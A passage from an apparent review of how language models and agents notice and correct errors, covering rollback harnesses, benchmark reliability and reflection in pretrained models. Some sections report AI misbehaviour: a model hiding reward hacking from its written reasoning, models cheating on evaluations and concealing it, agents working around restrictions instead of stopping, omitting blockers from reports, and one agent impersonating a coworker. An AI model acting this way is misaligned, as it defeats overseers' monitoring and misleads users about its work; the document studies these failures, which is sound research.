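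To succeed, the many short attempts also needed a reliable way to pick out a correct one. A program can check a Countdown solution instantly. When Qin and colleagues instead took the direct model's most common answer, the model did about as well as with a single attempt. Different correct solutions split the vote in Countdown, as different correct repairs would in a programming task. A programming agent with good tests could try several repairs in separate copies of the files and keep one that passes. An agent that writes a report has no such check, so it would have no reliable way to choose among extra attempts.

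### Backtracking without text

Some models reason without writing out their steps. Cui and Ye (2026) studied one in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*. Huginn-0125 is a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its internal state through the same group of layers many times before it answers. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of passes, so researchers can stop it after any pass and see what it would answer.

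Cui and Ye gave the model 260 four-option questions and recorded the probability of every option over 30 passes. When asked what starfish are classified as, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to the correct answer, "echinoderm".

They count a reversal when one option leads for at least three passes in a row, another later leads for at least three, and that second option is the final answer. Reversals occurred in 32% of cases, and those cases were 34% more accurate than the rest, but only 52% of them ended at the correct answer. The 34% is probably a relative difference, which would put accuracy without a reversal at about 39%. If it meant percentage points, that accuracy would be about 18%, which is worse than guessing.

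The comparison has the same weakness as counts in written traces, because the cases with and without reversals involve different questions. Reversals may have been more common on questions the model could answer. A stronger test, which the design allows, would be to compare the model's answers just before and just after each reversal.

Cui and Ye found that 72% of the abandoned answers were the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, as "fish" is close to "starfish". This suggests that later passes often override a superficial association. But their breakdown covers only wrong options, and the shares add up to 100%. Either the model never abandoned a right answer, or the breakdown leaves out those cases, in which backtracking would have done harm.

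They also varied question difficulty directly. The model took 54% more passes to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were unrelated to the question. When none of the options was correct, it did not settle within 30 passes. Harder questions therefore caused longer searches in this model, as the difficulty explanation requires. The study covers only one small model and multiple-choice questions, so it does not show how often larger models reverse themselves silently.

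### How far a trace shows what the model did

Written reasoning affects the answer. Kang and colleagues cut traces short at a proposed answer and had the model finish from there. It gave that same answer in more than 99.5% of cases. They used only traces that repeatedly reached the correct answer, so the figure might be lower when a model's answers are less consistent. In the experiments that inserted errors into unfinished solutions, the errors also changed what models wrote next and how often they succeeded.

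A trace can still leave out much of a model's reasoning, and newer models may be able to leave out more. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models are better at reasoning without written steps when their base models predict text more accurately, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also increase a model's control over what it writes in its trace. OpenAI calls these imperfect measures but expects traces to become less informative as models improve. *astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on GPT-6.2 Astra, describes both changes in that model and mentions OpenAI's use of recurrent depth, the technique behind Huginn.

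Training can also change what a trace mentions without making the same change to the model's behavior. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking reached the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results, which show that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to mention fewer of its hacks.

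The drop in vocabulary is also a poor estimate of how many hacks the model still disclosed. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and the number grew by 26%, as the signs of hacking did. The model would have mentioned about 89 hacks at the start and 80 of 126 at the end, a fall of only 10%. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46.

Google measured hacking, not backtracking, but a penalty on long or hesitant traces could have a similar effect. The model might learn to write "Wait" less often while backtracking just as often, and a count of marker words would then wrongly suggest a decline.

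## How agents notice and recover from errors during real tasks

An agent gets error messages and test results from its environment, so it often has better evidence of a mistake than a model working alone on a mathematics problem. But it may already have acted on the mistake by changing files, sending messages or placing orders, and correcting its reasoning doesn't undo those actions.

### A correct change of mind that came too late

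*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running on GPT-5.4 mini that had to repair a software library for reading FITS files, a format for astronomical images. The agent also had to catalogue a set of image files, six of which were deliberately malformed so that tests could check that the library rejects bad input. It had to leave those six unchanged.

The agent repaired the library correctly but then ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting. Under that setting, the program replaced every file it couldn't read with a valid image, so the library had nothing left to reject. The agent later created new malformed files, which the library correctly rejected, but their contents didn't match the originals. The run met nine of its ten requirements and failed.

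The agent was right that the tests needed malformed files, but it no longer had the original ones. In the billing example, the agent had overwritten only one number, and the old value was still in its prompt, so it could have changed the rate file back to 10.

Whether an action does permanent damage can also depend on when the agent takes it. In another of the researchers' tasks, an agent must remove leaked passwords from a repository's history and recover colleagues' work from deleted branches. That work survives only in old commits that no branch points to, and removing the passwords means discarding such commits. The agent can finish both jobs only by recovering the work first, because removing the passwords permanently destroys any work it hasn't yet recovered.

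### Evidence that agents overlook

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems working on questions or programming tasks. They had Claude read each run in full and record the earliest fault that led to the failure, any later evidence against that fault, and how the agents responded to the evidence. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the fault typically occurred 18% of the way through the run.

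In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run ended. In 41 of those 68, the evidence was in an agent's prompt, but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but did not act on it. For example, one verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms it was checking as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs.

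When agents did respond to a problem, they usually retried or made a new plan. None of the responses fully removed the error, typically because the new plan changed the next action but was still based on the same belief. In an extreme example from Wang and colleagues, an agent in a simulated company needed information from a coworker named Alex Turner. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

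These figures don't measure how often agents recover, because the study includes only failed runs. A run in which the agent noticed and repaired its error would probably have succeeded and been left out. Some of the failed runs do include repairs. In 11 runs, Claude placed the fatal error later than human annotators had, mostly because the agent had repaired the earlier error and then made another. Another limitation is that Claude judged each run in hindsight. The researchers checked those 11 cases by hand but report no wider human check of Claude's records. Claude did place the fatal error within one step of the human annotators' choice in 59% of the 88 labelled runs.

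Models seem to notice errors more easily when someone asks about them. In *BenchTrace* (2026), two models examined snapshots of agents' runs in six environments and judged whether something had gone wrong, where, and why. Only 6% of their judgments about whether there was an error were wrong, but they had much more trouble locating and explaining it. The researchers gave them the correct answer to each question before asking the next, so a wrong explanation didn't simply follow from a wrong location. Nobody asks agents these questions during an ordinary run, and models' tendency to overlook errors in their own replies may add to the problem.

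How often agents notice errors also depends on what counts as noticing. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, counts an agent as noticing an error only if it states that an earlier step was wrong and that it intends to correct it. An agent that acknowledges contrary evidence but carries on doesn't count as having noticed.

Wang and colleagues also had Claude assess which safeguards could have caught each error. An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored could have caught the error in 74% of runs, and rechecking the agent's beliefs against the environment could have caught it in 43%. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error came from the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it after being restored. Nobody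 has rerun the tasks with these safeguards in place.

### Announced errors and unreliable success

Agents cope well with errors that come with a message. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. When they made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, most models stayed nearly as accurate. A broken tool returns an error message, so the agent knows that it must retry or find another way. Most of the faults in Wang and colleagues' runs were wrong decisions and invented facts, which produce no such message.

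Rabanser and colleagues also asked each agent how confident it was in its finished work. Recent models' stated confidence matches their average success rate better than earlier models' did. But on GAIA, models haven't become noticeably better at reporting higher confidence when they succeed than when they fail. An agent that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is well calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which answers to check.

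The same agent can also succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and measured consistency as

(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and then averaged this over all tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. All the models had low or modest scores. The formula is severe, since a single different result costs 0.64 points, but it does show that agents often fail at tasks they can do.

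Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, a measure that combines consistency, the quality of confidence reports, and tolerance of faults and rewording. The study used only one harness per benchmark, and another might change the results. Inconsistency makes recovery more promising, because an agent that sometimes solves a task may succeed if it can return to an earlier point and try again.

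### Deciding when to go back, how far, and what to remember

The AgentRewind system saves a checkpoint whenever the model makes a decision. Each one pairs the conversation so far with the state of the agent's working folder. Recovery then takes four steps:

1. The agent judges that it can't make further progress and calls a rewind tool.
2. The harness shows it a list of checkpoints, with a summary of what the model wrote, what the tools did and which files changed after each.
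3. The agent chooses a checkpoint and writes a note about the abandoned attempt, such as which theories proved false.
4. The harness restores the conversation and the files, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

In the FITS task, an agent with AgentRewind made the same mistake with the catalogue program. It returned to the point just before it ran the program, which restored the six files and kept the repaired library. The note described the damage from the wrong setting. The agent then used the right setting and met all ten requirements. Another agent, which restarted the whole task with notes from earlier attempts, lost the repaired library at each restart. It failed 26 times, missing at least one requirement each time.

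Rollback-Induced Reflection, the system that *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* introduces, takes more of these decisions away from the acting agent. A reviewer, which is a separate call to the same model, examines the run when the agent asks for a rollback or when a set number of steps has passed. If the reviewer lets the run continue, it rates the urgency of another look as *u*, between 0 and 1. The next review comes after

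*L*min + (1 − *u*)(*L*max − *L*min)

steps. With the default limits of four and eight steps, an urgency of 0.75 leads to a review after five steps, and an urgency of 0.25 to one after seven.

If the reviewer chooses a rollback, the system first looks for the part of the run that probably contains the cause of the obstacle. It then picks the latest checkpoint in that part before the obstacle appears, so that the agent keeps as much valid work as possible.

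The memory that survives the rollback holds the goal, facts about the environment, milestones from earlier attempts and an analysis of the latest failure, but not the agent's current situation. If an agent takes a key from a drawer and later rolls back to before it opened the drawer, the memory may record that the drawer contains a key, but not that the agent has it, because that is no longer true.

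Both systems raised success rates, shown here in percent:

| System, test and model | Without rollback | With rollback |
|---|---|---|
| AgentRewind, MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | 62.2 | 87.8 |
| AgentRewind, Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 | 78.7 | 83.1 |
| Rollback-Induced Reflection, average of three tests, Qwen3-14B | 39.2 | 47.0 |
| Rollback-Induced Reflection, average of three tests, DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9 | 69.4 |
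| Rollback-Induced Reflection, average of three tests, Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9 | 76.5 |

The largest gain is on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks that Zhuang and colleagues built. Every task has a solution that needs no rollback, but many involve routine operations that destroy information. After each failed submission, the agent learns the first requirement it hasn't met, which helps it recognise that it is stuck. The much smaller gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, is probably a better guide to the gain on other tasks.

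A more direct comparison started from 50 runs that had failed. The researchers made two copies of each run and gave both the same prompt to try something different. One copy continued from the failed state, while the other was rewound to an earlier point. Rewinding rescued 15 runs, compared with four for continuing.

Rollback-Induced Reflection scored 3.0 to 6.6 points higher than the best competing method for each model. One competing method, *Reflexion*, keeps written lessons but doesn't restore an earlier state. It beat Rollback-Induced Reflection on GAIA with Qwen3.8-27B, 52.6% to 50.7%.

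### How much the harness contributes

Zhuang and colleagues removed parts of AgentRewind to see which ones mattered:

| Version, with GPT-5.4 on MettleBench | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than no rewinding. If the harness restores only the conversation, the agent's history no longer matches its files. Without the note, the agent loses what it learned and may repeat the failed attempt. Restoring the files but keeping the whole conversation helped only a little, perhaps because the abandoned steps still influenced the agent. Sinha and colleagues had found a similar effect when they put wrong answers into a model's history.

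Rollback-Induced Reflection also worked best when it combined memory with rollback. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated experiments, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 67.9% of tasks without recovery, 70.5% with memory alone, 69.4% with rollback alone and 76.8% with both. Frequent rollback can do more harm than good. An older method, GA-Rollback, went back about three times per task and succeeded in only 53.5%, while Rollback-Induced Reflection went back less than once per task on average.

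On MettleBench, changing the harness made as much difference as changing the model. Without rewinding, seven models in the same harness solved between 28.0% and 73.2% of tasks. AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's score from 62.2% to well above 73.2%. It also added 23.2 and 15.8 points in two other harnesses.

But a rewind tool doesn't help every model. In *Travel Back to Move Forward*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave one to agents based on Qwen3-4B, a small model, in four simulated environments. The tool changed the scores of an agent prompted with *ReAct* by at most one percentage point. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning fell from 54.6% to 51.6% in the puzzle game MineSweeper. The tool helped in all four environments, by 1.3 to 10.9 points, only after the researchers trained the model to rewind and to learn from abandoned attempts.

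Chen and colleagues describe how to measure the split of credit between model and harness as an open problem. These experiments suggest that no single percentage can capture that split, because the tool's value depends on whether the model recognises when to use it.

AgentRewind restores only the working folder and leaves network requests and other outside effects in place. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer and may wait two days for a manager's approval and three weeks for delivery. Its process may restart during these waits, so the harness records the result of every step that affects the outside world. After a crash, the program runs again but skips the completed steps, so it doesn't repeat a recorded order. An order for the wrong part also stays in the record, and rerunning the program doesn't correct it.

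### Measuring longer tasks

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent spends. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds where it crosses 50%. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

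A model's time horizon partly reflects how well it recovers from errors. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, estimated that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

A task's length doesn't fully determine its difficulty, though. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures came only from independent errors that were equally likely at every step, tasks of similar length would have similar success rates.

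The time horizons of the newest models are hard to measure because few tasks are long enough. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January suite take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the others. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% success at a task length beyond the data, and a few results can move that point a long way. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

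For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate also depended on how METR scored cheating, which means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. METR (2026) detected more of it in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. Its three ways of scoring gave very different results:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
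|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 by that standard. But a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving out those attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. METR considers none of the three resulting figures robust.

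METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much professional work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that employees of the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standards they apply to human work. The top models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

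*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an Epoch employee. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking them to compare drafts might not have led them to revise. A weak research plan doesn't produce an error message, so a model that misjudges its own plan is unlikely to try another.

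### Persistence past restrictions and unreported obstacles

When an agent meets an obstacle, it has to work out what kind it is. After a timeout, it should usually try again or find another way, but after a refused permission, it may need to stop and ask. Both can reach the model as a failed tool call. Developers want models to persist on long tasks, but a model that persists too readily may treat a limit on its authority as a technical fault.

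In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, and that in most cases they had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

An agent can also stop at an obstacle and fail to report it. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI said that in two tests the new models failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. A user who believes the work is complete won't know to fix the problem unless they check the work independently. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions.

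The harness can also limit misconduct. OpenAI tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra on computer tasks chosen to provoke misconduct. Astra caused fewer misaligned outcomes than the other frontier models tested, and fewer still with the protections OpenAI normally adds.

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. OpenAI had detected such incidents and shared them, which METR found somewhat reassuring. If a future model showed far fewer incidents, METR would consider whether it had learned to evade monitoring. Outside testers can't rule that out without deep access to the company's internal systems.

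## Self-correction in models that have only been pretrained

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that reflection had appeared in its model R1-Zero during reinforcement learning, although the model had no examples of reflection to imitate. The report influenced views on which training stage produces self-correction. Other researchers then looked for reflection in base models and found some.

### The "aha moment" in R1-Zero

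*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and fixed rules rewarded a correct result in the required format, regardless of how the model reasoned. Its score on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers became much longer.

An intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1-Zero was solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. This passage made the claim of self-correction famous, but it is weak evidence for it. The steps printed before the "aha" contain no error, although DeepSeek left out some text between them and the "aha" that may have contained one. The new attempt begins by squaring both sides, as the first did, and the excerpt ends before the model reaches an answer.

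The company also counted occurrences of ten words that its experts associated with reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "but" and "check". The total count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

Longer answers could account for much of this increase. Other researchers compared R1-Zero with its base model on 500 mathematics problems and found that both correct and incorrect answers had become about eight times as long. If DeepSeek's answers grew by a similar factor, the ten words together became no more frequent per page. The rise of "wait" from almost nothing is better evidence of a change in style. However, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, close to the point where "wait" became common, and reports that answers then became much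 longer.

### Reflection before reinforcement learning

The comparison of lengths comes from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which also tested whether base models already reflect. The researchers gave 500 competition problems from the MATH collection to six base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base. A base model may continue a question instead of answering it, so they chose a prompt for each model that made it likely to answer. For DeepSeek-V3-Base, this was the prompt from R1-Zero's training, which describes an assistant that thinks before it answers.

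Each model answered every question eight times at each of ten temperature settings, which control how random the output is, for a total of 40,000 answers per model. The researchers searched these answers for 15 expressions, such as "recheck" and "think again", and left out "wait" because it caused too many false positives. They also asked GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each answer contained reflection, and counted only the answers in which both methods found it.

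The two methods make different mistakes. The keyword search flagged "increase *k* and check again", which only meant that the model should try the next number. GPT-4o-mini misclassified an ordinary search through multiples of 4 as reflection. Requiring both methods to agree removes many such errors, but it also excludes reflection that uses none of the keyword search's 15 expressions.

Nearly all the base models produced some reflection, including DeepSeek-V3-Base. On a problem about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", then gave a correct formula for the number of entries. Another published example is less convincing because the model wrote "Aha!" before introducing a trigonometric identity but didn't withdraw anything it had written earlier.

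R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so reinforcement learning seems to have made an existing behaviour more common. This is the second of the three possible origins illustrated with the billing agent. Liu and colleagues also compared the accuracy of R1-Zero's answers with and without reflection. They took questions on which it had reflected at least once in eight attempts and sampled 100 new answers to each. On nearly half of these questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate than those without it. Differences in difficulty can't explain this, because each comparison is between answers to the same question.

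The researchers also identified a cause of longer answers that is unrelated to reflection. GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm DeepSeek used, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. The version they analysed then divides the resulting reward or penalty by the answer's length, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty it would receive in one of 100 tokens. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When the researchers removed this division and another adjustment while training a small Qwen model, its wrong answers became much shorter and its accuracy didn't suffer.

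A model can also correct itself without saying so. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites a replication of R1-Zero's training in which the model showed complex self-correction but never wrote anything like "that's an aha moment".

### Planted errors at successive stages of pretraining

Shah, Rushton and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, tested how self-correction changes during pretraining. They used OLMo-2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes checkpoints (copies saved during training). They tested 40 checkpoints of models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The earliest had been trained on 38 billion tokens, about 1% of its pretraining text.

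Ordinary answers contain too little reflection to measure easily, so the researchers put a flawed solution in the prompt, added "Wait," and let the model continue. For school mathematics, they had DeepSeek-V3 alter correct solutions, for example by doubling the starting number of apples, leaving out a calculation or adding a pointless one at the end. They kept only alterations that changed the final answer. A second version of the test used the model's own wrong answers as the flawed solutions, and included only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had answered wrongly.

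Shah and colleagues measured separately whether a model states an error and whether it corrects it. A model states an error if it acknowledges a mistake in the earlier reasoning, even if its new answer is also wrong. It corrects the error if it reaches the right answer, whether or not it mentions the mistake. On one logic question, a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint did both when it continued, "Wait, we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8."

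DeepSeek-V3 identified the stated errors. On three tests that people also labelled, at least 95% of the passages it identified were real cases, but it missed 24% to 39% of the cases people had found, so the measured rates are probably too low.

The table gives each measure's correlation with the logarithm of training compute, which is estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line increase, and 0 would mean no linear trend.

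| Questions | Planted error: stated | Planted error: corrected | Own error: stated | Own error: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic and language (BIG-Bench Hard) | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Predicting a program's input | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Predicting a program's output | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned version | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
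| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.09 |

When errors were planted, models both stated and corrected them more often as compute increased, on every test. When the errors were the models' own, stating them usually rose much more consistently than correcting them. When models predicted a program's input, they began to state their errors at earlier checkpoints than they began to correct them. Part of this difference is due to the choice of questions, which excluded any that a later checkpoint had learned to solve and so left only those that stayed too hard throughout pretraining.

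Correlations show a trend but not how common the behaviour is. The researchers also report that models corrected at least one planted error in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and test, and at least one of their own errors in 154. One success is weak evidence when a test contains up to 9,070 questions. As with CommonSenseQA, some successes may also be lucky guesses, because many BIG-Bench Hard questions are multiple-choice.

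Two other factors could explain some of the growth. A model that gets better at mathematics will solve more problems even after reading a flawed solution, so accuracy can rise without the model getting better at spotting errors. Also, every prompt contained an error, as in Tsui's experiments with "Wait", so a model that always objected would get a perfect score for stating errors.

### What "Wait" contributes

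Shah and colleagues also varied the ending of the flawed solution on GSM8K-Platinum. Some prompts had nothing added, and others ended with "Wait, I made a mistake". Even with nothing added, later checkpoints reached the right answer more often than earlier ones. Telling the model that there was a mistake helped much more. Accuracy with "Wait," alone fell between the two and closely followed

*e* × *A* + (1 − *e*) × *B*

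where *e* is the share of answers that state an error after "Wait,". *A* is the accuracy when the prompt admits a mistake, and *B* is the share of answers that are right without mentioning an error when nothing is added. Suppose *A* is 50% and *B* is 10%. If the model states an error in 40% of its answers, its accuracy is 26%. If further pretraining raises that share to 60%, accuracy rises to 34%, even if the model is no better at repairing errors it has been told about.

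"Wait," therefore seems to help mainly by getting the model to write that something is wrong. Once the model has written this, it does about as well as if the prompt had included that statement.

Another test used no trigger. It gave each model a flawed solution and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the wrong answer that followed from it and the right answer that contradicted it. Models generally assigned a higher probability to the wrong answer, as expected from training to continue text consistently. The difference shrank during pretraining and almost disappeared in some checkpoints of the largest model, but it didn't reverse.

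### Unprompted reflection in 0.6% of answers

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, measured how often a pretrained model reflects when given neither a planted error nor a trigger. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B the MATH-500 problems and searched its answers for words such as "wait", "reconsider" and "try again". About 0.6% of the answers contained one, or about three answers if the model attempted each of the 500 problems once.

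Even these few cases may not be corrections. In the example the researchers print, the model has to find the first term of a number sequence. Its eighth step is headed "Reconsider the relationship between geometric and arithmetic subsequences", but the model eventually answers 2 instead of the correct 504.

The rate would look higher with Liu and colleagues' method, which counts a question if any of eight answers contains reflection. If each answer independently had a 0.6% chance of containing reflection, about 4.7% of questions would count. Results such as "nearly all base models reflect" and "a base model almost never reflects" can therefore describe similar behaviour.

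To raise the rate, Zhu and colleagues used reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model DeepSeek fine-tuned on outputs from R1. They cut each trace just before a word such as "wait" and had the pretrained model continue it. The pretrained model then produced a reflection word in 18.6% of cases, whereas the fine-tuned model reflected in almost all of its own answers.

The researchers conclude that the pretrained model has a hidden capacity for reflection. The experiment shows that it can produce reflection in a suitable context without any change to its weights. But the inserted text also gave it a style to imitate. Traces from the fine-tuned model are conversational and full of second thoughts, and a model trained to continue text should continue in the same style. Distinguishing error recognition from imitation would require comparing the 18.6% with how often the pretrained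 model writes "wait" at points in the same traces where the fine-tuned model continued without expressing doubt.

The two models differ in more than fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues describe the fine-tuned model as a descendant of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but DeepSeek lists the model's starting point as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a version with additional mathematical training. Some of the gap between 0.6% and almost 100% could come from the mathematical training.

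### Base models that learned from other models

A base model that corrects itself might have learned to do so from people who corrected themselves in writing. It might also have learned from other models' text, which developers now include in pretraining data. In that case, the behaviour could have come from another model's fine-tuning.

This objection is strongest for Qwen. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Qwen's developers generated pretraining data in mathematics, code and general knowledge with two earlier instruction-trained models, Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) describes large synthetic datasets generated by an older Qwen programming model.

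The models' behaviour also suggests that their training data contained many questions followed by answers. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests when given only the question, compared with 23.8% when first shown four worked examples, the traditional method. They suspect that its developers pretrained it on questions joined directly to their answers. The study that reported the 0.6% figure used a Qwen2.5 model, so it can show that reflection existed before fine-tuning but not that the model learned it from people.

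Other developers have since used Qwen's output in the same way. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes adding about 1.7 million synthetic samples to the model's third training phase, including new answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B generated for mathematics questions. Such data could give one model's "base" version a habit that another model acquired in training.

Liu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B also produced reflective passages, often with the phrase "think again". They suggest that model families prefer different phrases because their pretraining data differ, but they didn't trace the phrases to particular texts. Llama's output alone therefore can't show whether it learned them from people or from other models.

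DeepSeek-V3-Base is an intermediate case. DeepSeek says that it trained the model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The model's knowledge cutoff is July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, which DeepSeek calls the first reasoning model. DeepSeek-V3-Base therefore can't have learned to reflect from o1's output, though it could have picked up phrases such as "let me double-check" from earlier chatbots.

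To address this problem, DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was also released before o1, in August 2024. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. This is good evidence that a model can learn to reason better without traces from a reasoning model. It is only indirect evidence about reflection, because the comparison measures correct answers and Qwen2-Math-7B could still have been trained on text from ordinary chatbots.

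### Evidence from web pages collected before 2023

The OLMo-2 results are the most reliable because the developers documented the training data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the first stage used mostly web text and that the developers added synthetic mathematics only in mid-training. According to token counts in *Diffract* (2026), about 99% of the 10.7 billion tokens in the mathematics part of the mid-training mix were synthetic. All 40 checkpoints that Shah and colleagues tested came from the first stage, before the models were trained on this material.

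The web pages can also contain very little ChatGPT output, because they were gathered between 2013 and 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022. They come from a collection described in *DataComp-LM* (2024), which excludes later years to avoid large amounts of model-written text. The date limit doesn't cover the rest of the first-stage data, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists as academic papers, mathematical web pages and proofs, code, and encyclopedic text from other collections.

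Models influenced which pages OLMo-2 learned from, because its developers used a small classifier to rank pages and kept the top 10%. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) explains that the classifier's examples of good text came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, and from popular explanations on Reddit. The selection therefore favoured pages that resembled a chatbot's answers or a patient explanation. The selected pages were still nearly all written by people, but they weren't a typical sample of human writing.

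The OLMo-2 checkpoints are therefore good evidence that a model can learn some self-correction from text written almost entirely by people, but much weaker evidence that such text teaches a model to backtrack without prompting. In most of the tests, the researchers supplied the "Wait,", and even then the models corrected few of their own errors.

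## Training models to self-correct and backtrack

Researchers at Google DeepMind found in 2024 that fine-tuning a model to imitate examples of successful corrections barely improved its ability to self-correct.

### Why imitating corrections often fails

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve competition problems from the MATH dataset, then asked it to correct any error and rewrite the solution. They didn't tell the model whether its first answer was right. Accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first answers to 41.4% on the rewritten ones.

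The researchers then used two methods to build training examples from the model's own attempts. STaR kept only the attempts in which the model corrected a wrong first answer. Pair-SFT joined a wrong answer to a separate correct answer to the same problem. The researchers also tried adding pairs of two correct answers, to teach the model when to keep its first answer.

The table converts their results into the two rates from the revision formula. SCoRe is the method they developed afterwards.

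| Training | First answer | Second answer | Wrong answers repaired (*c*) | Right answers spoiled (*w*) |
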